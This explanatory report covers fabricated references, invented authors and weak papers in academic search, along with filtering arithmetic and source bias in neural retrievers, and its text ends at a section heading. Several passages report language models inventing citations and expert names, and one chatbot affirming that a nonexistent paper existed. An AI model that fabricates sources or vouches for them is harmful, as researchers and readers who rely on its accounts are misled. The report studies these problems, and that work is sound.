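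False alarms are so common that a careless audit can be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012.

The original audit had used references extracted from PDFs. The extraction often deleted the space between a paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, and the words that followed. The software then looked up the DOI with those words attached, found nothing, and recorded a fabrication. It also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted no references at all from 16 of the 50 papers. In a second check of the 939 citations classed as phantoms, 652 led to the cited work and none turned out to be fabricated. For the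 new audit, İlter used the papers' source files instead of the PDFs. Two papers contained 11 of the 13 real fabrications.

Of the 13, nine combined parts of real publications. Two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that checks only identifiers would have accepted them. İlter judged the doubtful cases with help from an AI assistant, and no second person independently checked the verdicts.

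Zhao and colleagues' software could make similar mistakes, and it also had to read PDFs for some arXiv papers. İlter's first audit had no baseline, but Zhao and colleagues had one from 2021. Subtracting it removes the effect of any mistake that the software made as often in 2021 as in later years.

| Audit | Papers checked | Papers affected | References affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | 0.22% in 2025 | about 0.004%, 2023 to early 2026 |
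| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% | not given |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight computing conferences | 1.61% in 2025 | about 0.03%, 2020–2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central | not given | 0.27% in August 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv | not given | 0.39% in August 2025 |
| İlter | 50 surveys of AI research | 8% | 0.14% |

The percentages differ partly because the audits define a bad reference differently and partly because reference lists vary in length. The surveys in İlter's sample had about 185 references each, so each paper had many chances to include a bad one.

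### How an invented reference becomes a search result

A fabricated reference begins as a line of text at the end of a paper. On Google Scholar it can become a search result of its own:

1. A researcher asks a language model for references, and the model invents one. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations in computer science, and between 14% and 95% of each model's citations failed their check.
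2. The researcher pastes the reference into a manuscript. In a survey by the same team, 39 of 94 researchers said they copied ready-formatted references without checking them.
3. The reviewers don't notice. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 23 did not check reference lists thoroughly.
4. After publication, Google Scholar's software fails to match the reference to a document and may create a citation-only entry for it. Tay suspects that it does this only once several papers have cited the same work.
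5. Someone finds the entry, or copies the reference from the published paper, and cites it again. The count rises, and the entry looks more trustworthy to the next person.

Chatbots and library software can make nonexistent papers look real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page. That page was for a different article that had cited it. Library software can turn a reference to a nonexistent paper into what looks like a catalogue record, with a way to request a copy.

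Zhao and colleagues measured part of this process by looking for references to nonexistent documents that still appeared on Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or as a title in another paper. Of the references they checked, the share that fit this description has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

Some citation-only entries stand for real works, such as Tay's blog posts, which scholarly papers have cited. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on hardware security that existed only in citation records, and they thought it might be an internal report that outsiders can't see. Google Scholar users can exclude citation-only entries from their results, but this also removes the entries for real works.

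Zhao and colleagues' main estimate may leave out the most-cited fabrications. Their method counts a title as real once a citation-only entry for it has three citations, so it would have counted the paper that Tay investigated as real.

Researchers do copy references without looking at the paper. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations under that title. The error may have come from a website's "cite" button rather than a language model. There is less evidence that researchers copy references to invented papers. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a statement on the *Lancet* audit, describes one article in which 18 of 30 references were fake. It adds that other articles have already cited some of the fake references and that some appear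 in systematic reviews, but gives no numbers. İlter considers it an open question whether later papers copy references of the mixed kind.

Academic search engines can also match fabricated references to real papers. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. Naddaf and Quill report that the title in the reference resembled that of a 2021 preprint, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference in March.

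Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex appear to avoid creating entries for works known only from citations, but if their matching is too loose, they can credit a real paper with a citation it never received. The credit would tend to go to established researchers. Zhao and colleagues report that real people named in fabricated references on arXiv had 69% more publications than authors named in comparable genuine references.

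### Authors who do not exist

*The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), published by 404 Media in August, reported on papers by authors whom language models had apparently made up. It was about a June study, *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), in which models asked to invent experts kept returning to the same names. One version of Anthropic's Claude produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its answers, and Google's Gemini favoured "Aris Thorne".

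The researchers then searched academic sources for these names and found 436 records on ResearchGate. The monthly number of pages with the suspicious surnames reached 62 in April 2026, while the number for a set of comparison surnames stayed between 2 and 11. One profile listed 35 papers that had no citations, covered subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, and included invented names among the co-authors.

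A larger group was on Zenodo, an open repository that is run by the physics laboratory CERN and gives every upload a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles from the earlier results that have no registered publisher. They found 1,655 records with publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but time stamps that uploaders can't change show that 99% of the records were created in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search did not include any author's name.

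Because the DOIs are real, any index that collects DOI records could take in these papers. By May 2026, however, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and Brzozowski and Chung write that the contamination had not yet spread. Maiberg repeats their warning but leaves out this finding. Semantic Scholar did have two other papers credited to an invented author, "Elara Voss".

Like a search for a chatbot phrase, a search for an invented name can't show whether someone looking for a subject would come across the paper. Names also make a poor filter, because there are certainly real people called Elena Vasquez. Brzozowski and Chung relied on finding no one by that name in the stated field at the stated institution.

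### What ordinary searches return

None of these studies entered ordinary research questions into a search engine and assessed the results. The evidence on ordinary searches is indirect.

On a narrow topic, being indexed may be almost enough to put a paper on the first page of results. For example, Maupin and colleagues' six papers all cover the same lifestyle score and kidney disease. A search for both terms probably has few other papers to return, so some of the six will very likely appear on the first page. On a broad topic such as high blood pressure, a new paper with no citations has much less chance because it competes with thousands of older, well-cited ones. Limiting the search to recent years removes most of that competition.

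The nearest thing to evidence that weak papers displace better ones in search results also comes from Maupin and colleagues. The three weak papers on vitamin D and depression had far more citations on Google Scholar than the more careful analysis. They may well rank higher as a result, but citations are only one factor in Google Scholar's ranking, and the researchers did not report the order of the results.

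A direct test would run the same queries repeatedly over a long period. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues did this for web search in a 2024 study of spam. They sent a fixed set of product-review queries to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over about a year and examined the pages returned to see whether spam was gaining or losing places in the results.

*Crossing the Academic Ocean?* (2020), a review of the information scientist Judit Bar-Ilan's work, lists several studies from 2002 to 2006 that tracked search engines' results or rankings over time. No similar study of academic search since 2022 seems to have been published, so the claim that generated papers have displaced better ones from the top results is untested. Laboratory experiments can show whether a ranking model ranks generated text above human-written text, but not what a working search engine has returned to its users.

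A study comparing search results from different years would have to allow for ordinary fluctuation. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2018) collected a sample of 64,000 documents in 2014 and repeated the procedure four months later. One or two extra citations could move a document into or out of the top 1,000 results for a query. Identical queries can also give slightly different results on different computers, or on the same computer a short time later. Researchers would need to run each query several times in quick succession before concluding that results have changed from one year to the next.

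Researchers comparing search results across years would also need experts to judge the papers without knowing which year's results included them. The experts would have to rate a paper's soundness separately from whether AI wrote the text, or a rise in well-translated papers would look like a decline in quality. With ten results for each of a few hundred queries, they would have to judge several thousand papers per round, which may be why nobody seems to have done such a study.

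It is also too late to record what Google Scholar showed in 2021. Old copies of the OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar databases could partly make up for this. A team could apply the same simple ranking formula to a copy from 2022 and a copy from 2026, and have experts compare the top ten results. That would show whether changes in the index alone were enough to push sound papers down the list, but not how Google's own ranking had changed.

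## Why a growing share of weak papers makes filtering harder

There is a reasonable argument that low-quality papers shouldn't displace better ones in academic search results. It has three premises:

1. Readers look only at the top few results.
2. The signals that put papers in order favour good ones.
3. Adding weak (that is, low-quality) papers to the index doesn't change those signals.

If all three conditions hold, another million weak papers will do no harm, because they will end up on page 50 or later of the results, where almost nobody looks.

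### Testing the premises

Readers of search results mostly click on those near the top. In 2018, 80% of clicks on PubMed's results were on the first page, according to Kiester and Turp (2022), in *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes*. On Google's web search, the top five results received over 86% of clicks in the tracking data of *You are how (and where) you search?*. Users of LIVIVO, a search portal for the life sciences, went a little deeper, but *Overview of LiLAS 2021* (2022) found that they rarely clicked anything after the fifth page. This habit protects readers from weak papers only if the top results are sound, because one fabricated paper is a third of the evidence for someone who opens three.

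PubMed's default ranking is a useful test of the second premise because its workings are public. PubMed first ranks papers with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A machine-learning model then reorders the top 500 results. PubMed had no set of ideal answers to train this model on, so it used records of users' clicks. Kiester and Turp point out that people may click the first mildly relevant result or the best of a poor selection, and that they click high-ranked results more often anyway. People also click before they have read the paper, so a polished weak paper can get as many clicks as a sound one.

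Some older evidence supports the third premise. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer, in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, explain why the share of relevant documents among the first few results tends to rise as a collection grows. A search engine ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and a larger collection has more documents with a high likelihood to fill the same top places. Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003), in *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*, showed mathematically that the share typically rises but levels off for some distributions of scores.

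This reasoning compares a collection with a random sample of itself, so the proportion of relevant documents stays the same as the collection grows. Koolen and Kamps (2010), in *The Impact of Collection Size on Relevance and Diversity*, made this comparison with 50 million web pages and warned that real collections are unlikely to grow so evenly. If weak papers multiply faster than good ones, most of the new candidates for the top places are weak. Even when the proportion stayed the same, the top results repeated each other more as the collection grew. The top ten results for 50 topics covered about 50 subtopics in total when the engine searched 40% of the pages, but only 41 when it searched all of them.

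Weak papers can also make the signals themselves less reliable. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models peer review as a measurement of a paper's true quality that gets noisier when each reviewer has more papers to read. Estimates from ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025 support that assumption. If it is right, extra weak papers also make reviewers' verdicts on good papers less accurate. Citations may become less reliable too. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns that generated surveys could collect citations simply because they are easy to find, though it doesn't measure this.

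A journal's name could lose its value as a signal of quality quite suddenly. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a journal whose acceptance is worth more to an author when a larger share of its accepted papers are genuine contributions. Weak papers that get through lower that share, so some researchers with genuine work stop submitting, which lowers the share further. Once there are enough weak papers, the model has no stable outcome in which researchers with genuine work keep submitting.

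Volume can do harm even if the signals don't change. If each irrelevant document has a small probability *p* of scoring above the right one, the chance that at least one of *n* such documents does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at one in a million, that chance is about 10% for 100,000 documents and 63% for a million. Reimers and Gurevych (2020) tested the effect with 6,980 real search queries in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*. They began with an index of little more than the correct passages and added others until it held 8.8 million. They scored each query as one divided by the correct passage's rank, or zero if it ranked below tenth, and averaged the scores. For BM25, the average fell from 0.80 with 10,000 passages to 0.18 with all 8.8 million. For their best neural retriever, which turns texts into vectors and looks for those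 closest to the query's, it fell from 0.91 to 0.29.

Some of the added passages were probably good answers that nobody had labelled, which would exaggerate the fall, so the researchers also added random strings of letters. With 100 million of these in the index, the same retriever ranked one above the correct passage for 7% of queries. BM25 never did, because random strings seldom contain the query's words. A weak paper on the right topic does contain them, so BM25 has no such advantage against it. Newer systems also lose accuracy as collections grow. In *As We May Search* (2026), a neural retriever's score for ordering the top ten results fell from 0.99 out of 1 with 1,000 documents to 0.79 with 500,000.

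A growing share of weak papers doesn't make it much harder to find one known paper by its exact title. Few other papers contain all the same words, so the paper keeps its place in the results even among a million weak papers on the subject, though a citation-only entry with a garbled version of the title may appear beside it.

### How the share of weak papers limits a filter

Suppose a filter removes 65% of weak papers and 5% of good ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 papers, depending on how many are weak. The last column gives the percentage of weak papers the filter would have to remove, while still removing 5% of good ones, for weak papers to make up only 3.9% of those left.

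| Weak before | Weak survivors | Good survivors | Weak after | Catch rate needed for 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% | 65% |
| 30% | 105 | 665 | 13.6% | 90.9% |
| 60% | 210 | 380 | 35.6% | 97.4% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of weak papers for each good one:

odds after = odds before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-positive rate).

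For this filter the fraction is 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, so filtering multiplies the odds that a paper is weak by 0.37, whatever they were before. If the share of weak papers grows from 10% to 60%, those odds rise from 0.11 to 1.5, a factor of 13.5, and the odds among papers that pass the filter rise by the same factor.

People who audit the rejected papers may think the filter has improved as the share of weak papers grows. When 10% of papers are weak, it removes 65 weak papers and 45 good ones, so about 41% of the removals are mistakes. When 60% are weak, it removes 390 weak papers and 20 good ones, so only 5% are mistakes. But the share of weak papers among those that pass is nine times as large.

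Several filters in a row could offset the larger share of weak papers if their mistakes were independent. Starting from 60%, three filters of this kind would reduce the share to 7% and a fourth to 2.7%, and the four together would also remove about 19% of the good papers. But filters that depend on similar evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so a fluent paper with a clean reference list and invented data could pass all four.

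A filter also can't reach a catch rate of 97.4% if more than 2.6% of the weak papers are of a kind it can't recognise. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed submissions from valid ones of marginal value, which pass any check of correctness. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that the second kind will be the bigger problem, because technically correct but unexciting papers are harder to reject than obviously bad ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a check that catches every flawed paper and no marginal ones has a catch rate of 50%.

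False positives can cancel most of a filter's benefit. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If the corrected versions count as good papers, removing everything those referees flagged would multiply the odds that a remaining paper is weak by 0.83. A collection that was 60% weak would still be 56% weak, and would lose most of its good papers.

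The share of weak papers also varies a lot between subjects. *The landscape of biomedical research* maps papers by the similarity of their abstracts and finds that retracted papers cluster together. In one region, which covers cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, 4.2% of papers had been retracted, and in one part of it 11.8% had. A filter that works well enough across PubMed as a whole could leave many more weak papers in the results of a search on microRNA.

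### The best of many weak papers

A search engine can leave weak papers in its results if it ranks them below the top places. Suppose it gives every paper a score, and the scores of the weak papers on a topic follow a normal curve. Most weak papers then score near their average, but readers see only the highest-scoring papers. As the number of weak papers grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the highest score among them rises, on average, from 3.24 to 3.85 standard deviations above their mean.

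Whether that matters depends on how much higher the good papers score. Suppose the topic also has 20 good papers, whose scores have the same spread but a higher average. The tenth-best of them will score close to that average, so a weak paper needs roughly that score to reach the first page. The table shows the expected number of weak papers that score above the good papers' average.

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | 1,000 weak papers | 10,000 weak papers |
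|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 228 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

With a gap of three, a reader would typically find about one weak paper on the first page if the index holds 1,000 of them. If it holds 10,000, more weak papers than good ones would score above the good papers' average. A gap of about 4.5 would make even 10,000 weak papers nearly harmless, because there would be about a 97% chance that none of them scored above that average. By comparison, if the filter in the earlier example worked by setting a minimum score, its error rates would imply a gap of only about two.

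These figures are rough. Citation counts, for example, don't follow a normal curve, and 10,000 papers made from one template will have similar scores, so the best of them may score no higher than the best of a few hundred independent papers. In the model, a tenfold increase in weak papers raises their best score by only about 0.6 standard deviations, so a modest improvement in the ranking could offset it.

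Repeated revision makes weak papers harder to filter out than volume does. If an author generates ten versions of each of 10,000 papers and keeps the highest-scoring version of each, all 100,000 versions still come from the same distribution, and the best scores about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. But an author who starts each revision from the best version so far can build on earlier gains. If the average weak paper starts five standard deviations below the average good one and each round of revision adds half a standard deviation, four rounds reduce the gap to three. The expected number of weak papers that score above the average good one then rises from 0.003 to 13.

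Researchers can revise good papers too, but the gap in scores between good and weak papers stays the same only if both gain equally. No outsider can see Google Scholar's scores, though authors can test a draft on a public retrieval model or an automated reviewer, or send it to another journal after a rejection. The danger is greatest when revision can raise a score without improving the research. If only better research could raise the score, revision would turn weak papers into good ones. Similarly, Bichler and Gopal conclude that the less effort polishing takes, the more a journal gains by committing to ignore polish, even though this makes its selection somewhat less accurate.

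### What the reader is searching for

*What every researcher should know about searching* (Gusenbauer and Haddaway, 2020) distinguishes lookup, exploratory and systematic searches. In a lookup, the searcher has a narrow goal and usually stops at the first result that fits. This is safe for finding a known paper but risky for checking a fact. For example, someone looking up vitamin D and depression may stop at a weak paper and never reach a more careful analysis.

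People use exploratory searches to learn about a field. They start with a vague goal, pick up the vocabulary as they go, and stop when they feel well enough informed. Newcomers are the least able to recognise a weak paper, and they can mistake six papers that repeat one finding for six independent confirmations. Generated surveys are a particular problem because surveys are a natural place to start. Having a language model select the papers has drawbacks too. When Lahlou and colleagues had a model and human researchers choose from the same 280 papers on food systems, the two selections overlapped by only 20%, and the reviews the model wrote from the two selections differed in outlook.

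Readers may not want to read more of a list to make up for its weaker results. In *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*, Ostapyk, Askin and colleagues (2026) tracked 344 reference lists that librarians in Winnipeg had prepared for health-care staff. The staff opened no links in 44% of the lists and more than 20 in only 3%. Lists with more links to scholarly papers were less likely to get any clicks. Some staff may have found what they needed in the abstracts, which the librarians included where they could.

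Following new work is harder still, because new papers have almost no citations. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a search on a topic can now return hundreds or thousands of recent preprints with the right vocabulary, and that similarity to the topic doesn't show which of them are worth reading closely. Readers who follow new work also see a higher share of weak papers if that share is growing. Suppose an index has 1,000 older papers on a topic, 5% of them weak, and 400 from this year, 40% of them weak. Overall, 15% of the papers are weak, but a reader who sorts by newest first starts with this year's papers, of which 40% are weak.

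### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a question, using a search that others can repeat. The first premise of the optimistic argument fails here, because reviewers have to screen every result, however low it ranks. In the small sample of *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, the median systematic review had 5,092 records to screen, and a median of 0.6% of records were included in the final report. Two people often assess each record. Among reviews that worked this way, *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods* found a median of 132 records per person for the smallest searches and 6,516 for those with more than 10,000 results.

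Weak papers on the right topic take longer to screen than irrelevant ones. *Applying machine classifiers to update searches* reports an average screening time of 7 seconds for records a classifier scored least relevant and 214 seconds for those it scored most relevant, though each average comes from only five records. At those speeds, one person would need about two hours to screen 1,000 extra irrelevant records and about 60 hours to screen 1,000 extra plausible ones, not including time spent reading full texts.

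Software can do part of this work. According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, AI-assisted screening generally keeps 88% to 96% of eligible studies and excludes 44% to 81% of ineligible ones. Few reviewers seem to rely on it so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 evidence syntheses from 2017 to 2024 and found that about 5% reported using machine learning, rising to 12% in the last year. But eligibility depends on things like the patients, the treatment and the study design, so even a perfect screening tool would keep a fabricated trial that met those criteria.

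Few systematic reviews are known to have used paper-mill articles as evidence, but the number has grown. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences and found 299, or 0.15%, that had used retracted paper-mill articles as evidence. The yearly number rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, perhaps because journals hadn't yet retracted the newer articles. The true figure is probably much higher, since the study could look only for the 10,409 already retracted articles that Retraction Watch had linked to paper mills. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged about 25 times that many papers in cancer research alone, although some of them were flagged wrongly.

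Checking for retractions would have prevented only some of these errors. Of the 385 times a review used one of the articles, 124 came after the retraction and 261 came before it, when reviewers had no notice to find.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results of 3,902 meta-analyses after removing the retracted trials, of which each had at least one. Statistical significance changed in 16.0% of the meta-analyses and the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Journals had retracted the trials for various reasons, so these figures reflect the effect of unreliable trials in general, not just generated ones. They apply only to meta-analyses that include retracted trials, which most presumably don't. The team also found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from reviews with distorted conclusions.

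Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable. The odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more. Size protects a meta-analysis only while bad trials are a small share of the total. If 40% of the trials are fabricated and the fabricated ones all favour the drug, a meta-analysis of 20 trials is about as biased as one of ten, but its narrower margin of error makes the wrong answer look more certain.

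## Ranking by text, and whether it favours generated writing

A paper posted yesterday has no citations, so its place in search results depends largely on how well its text fits the query. Some ranking methods compare words, usually with BM25, the formula PubMed applies first. Others use neural retrievers, which compare vectors. Many neural retrievers rank generated text above human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call *source bias*.

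### Matching words with BM25

BM25 gives a document points for every query word it contains, and the sum is its score. The points for one word are

IDF × (*k* + 1)*f* / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*)),

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter, and 1.2 and 0.75 are common values. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer words. If *n* of the *N* documents in the index contain the word,

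IDF = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

Suppose a nurse searches 100,000 abstracts for "fasting hypertension". If 1,000 of them contain "fasting" and 5,000 contain "hypertension", the IDF values are 4.59 and 2.94. An abstract of average length that has "fasting" three times and "hypertension" once then scores

4.59 × 6.6/4.2 + 2.94 × 2.2/2.2 ≈ 10.2.

Using "fasting" 30 times instead of three would raise the score only from 10.2 to 12.7, so stuffing a paper with keywords gains little. An abstract twice as long with the same word counts would score 8.0. An abstract about an invented trial would also score 10.2 if it had the same length and word counts, because nothing else enters the formula.

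### Matching meaning with neural retrievers

If an abstract uses only the term "high blood pressure", BM25 gives it no points for the query word "hypertension". A neural retriever can match the two terms. It turns the query and each document into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. To score a document, it multiplies each number in the query's vector by the corresponding number in the document's vector and adds the products.

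Developers train these models by contrast. Each training example has a query, a passage that somebody labelled as relevant to it, and some other passages. If the relevant passage scores *s* and the others score *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the usual quantity to minimise is

loss = −ln( e<sup>*s*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*</sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + …) ).

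If the relevant passage scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce the loss, which moves the relevant passage's vector closer to the query's and the other passages' vectors further away.

The most widely used training set for retrievers is MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions with passages labelled as answering them. Nobody can tell from a passage alone whether the data behind a scientific claim exist, so a retriever trained on these labels learns to recognise text that looks like an answer, but not to judge whether it is correct.

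### Measuring source bias

To test for source bias, researchers use a language model to rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning. They put both versions into one collection and check which one a retriever ranks higher.

One measure uses the top five results and gives more weight to those ranked higher. The passage at rank *i* has a weight of 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *i*), so the five weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which total 2.95. The measure is the human-written passages' share of that total minus the generated passages' share. It ranges from −1, if all five passages are generated, to +1, if all five are human-written.

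Suppose a list has generated passages at ranks 1, 2 and 4 and human-written passages at ranks 3 and 5. The weights of the generated passages add up to 2.06, or 70% of the total, and the human-written passages have the other 30%. The result is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Averages over many queries are usually much closer to zero. An average of −0.05 means generated passages have 52.5% of the weight and human-written ones have 47.5%.

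*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "source bias" for neural retrievers' tendency to favour generated text. The study used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to rewrite two collections, including SciFact, a set of 5,183 scientific abstracts for checking claims. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) repeated the test and got the same result. For example, a retriever called ANCE ranked the generated version of the correct abstract first for 24.7% of the claims and the human version first for 15.3%. Dai and colleagues also released *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark of 16 datasets built in a similar way.

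### Results on scientific collections

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far, of 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five retrievers were trained on relevance labels, mostly from MS MARCO, five were general-purpose models trained for many text tasks, and three were trained on text without labels. The table gives each group's range of average scores on the four collections of scientific or medical text.

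| Collection | Trained on relevance labels | General-purpose | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | −0.06 to −0.03 | −0.21 to +0.02 | −0.10 to +0.02 |
| SCIDOCS | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.06 to +0.52 | +0.03 to +0.27 |
| NFCorpus | −0.09 to −0.07 | −0.14 to +0.03 | −0.35 to +0.13 |
| TREC-COVID | −0.34 to −0.13 | −0.24 to +0.01 | −0.22 to +0.16 |

The retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured generated text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The other two groups gave mixed results. On SCIDOCS, which tests whether a retriever can find the papers a given paper cites, all three models trained without labels favoured human-written text.

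The effect on SciFact and SCIDOCS is small. At −0.07, generated passages hold 53.5% of the weight in the top five. On TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research, they hold between 57% and 67%. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so its averages are less certain. It also has about 430 relevant documents per query, compared with about one in SciFact. When so many documents fit a query about equally well, a slight preference for one style may decide more of the ranking positions.

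Length also explains some of the difference. The generated passages in Cocktail are mostly shorter than the originals, by 16% in TREC-COVID, and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. Huang and colleagues had another model write versions that were longer than the originals. With these longer versions, the average for the five label-trained retrievers on TREC-COVID went from −0.23 to −0.10, and only one of the five still showed a significant preference. On SciFact and SCIDOCS, all five averages stayed negative, but several were close to zero.

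The bias does not seem to be specific to Llama 2's style. When the team replaced Llama 2's passages with ones by Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, the label-trained retrievers' averages on SCIDOCS were between −0.03 and −0.10. The retrievers are fairly small and mostly date from 2020 to 2023, so newer ones could behave differently.

### Is predictable text the cause?

Dai and colleagues suggested that generated text is easier for a retriever to match because it has a more focused meaning and less noise. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed more specifically that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about each word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Generated text usually has lower perplexity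 than human text, and some text detectors rely on this difference. In SCIDOCS, Huang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 14.5 for the human-written passages and 10.3 for Llama 2's versions.

Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Less random versions had lower perplexity and received higher scores from ANCE, a neural retriever. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in three collections. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because most neural retrievers start out as language models. Under some simplifying assumptions, a change that makes a text easier to predict also raises its relevance score. If so, a retriever that models language better will retrieve better but also be more biased toward generated text.

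To estimate the effect of perplexity on scores, the team used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. On SCIDOCS, the estimated effect had the expected direction for all six retrievers but was significant for only one. The method assumes that rewriting changes a passage's score only by changing its perplexity. But rewriting also changes length and vocabulary, so the estimate would include any effect of those changes.

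Later evidence has weakened the explanation that retrievers favour generated text because it is more predictable. Xion and Nejdl used the retriever's own encoder to measure the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each human passage and its rewritten version. The more predictable version had the higher relevance score in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. Contriever, a retriever from Meta, clearly favoured generated text on SciFact after training on MS MARCO, yet the more predictable version scored higher in only 46% of pairs. Huang and colleagues found that scores rose as perplexity fell in 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, but the correlations were between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounted for only about a thousandth of the variation in scores.

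### How relevance training produces the bias

Both 2026 studies trace the bias to training data. Huang and colleagues took the three retrievers that had learned without labels, trained them on MS MARCO and repeated the test:

| Retriever | SciFact | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 → −0.09 | +0.03 → −0.05 | −0.14 → −0.28 |
| E5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | +0.06 → −0.07 | −0.22 → −0.27 |
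| SimCSE | −0.06 → −0.04 | +0.27 → −0.04 | +0.16 → −0.21 |

After training, all nine averages were negative. Seven had moved towards generated text. The other two, both on SciFact, were already negative before training and moved slightly away from generated text.

This may be because labelled passages differ from the rest in style as well as relevance. People tend to label well-edited passages as good answers, while the remaining passages are more mixed. In MS MARCO, the labelled passages have lower perplexity on average and slightly rarer words, and generated text differs from human text in the same two ways.

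Contrastive training can turn such a difference into points. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises the loss is, apart from a constant for each query,

score = ln( *p*<sub>relevant</sub> / *p*<sub>other</sub> ),

where the two probabilities are those of meeting the document among the relevant passages for that query and among the others. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, smooth prose is twice as common in the relevant group. Smooth prose then earns a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the style doesn't help to answer the question.

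The vectors are consistent with this account. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of each human-written passage from that of its generated version and averaged the differences. The resulting direction was similar in most collections and partly matched the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages. Rewriting a passage with a model therefore moves its vector somewhat as if the passage had become more relevant.

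However, training on relevance labels doesn't always make retrievers favour generated text. When Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on human-written Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, all four came to prefer human text on that dataset. Contriever ranked the correct human passage first for 41.7% of questions and its generated version first for 14.6%. After training on generated versions of the same passages, it ranked the human passage first for 22.1% and the generated version first for 36.7%. Training on SciFact gave mixed results. If developers collect training data from a web that contains more and more generated text, future retrievers may learn a stronger preference for it. Huang and colleagues regard relevance training as a plausible contributor to this preference but not the sole cause, because changing the training passages also changes how hard they are to tell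 apart.

### BM25 and the wording of the query

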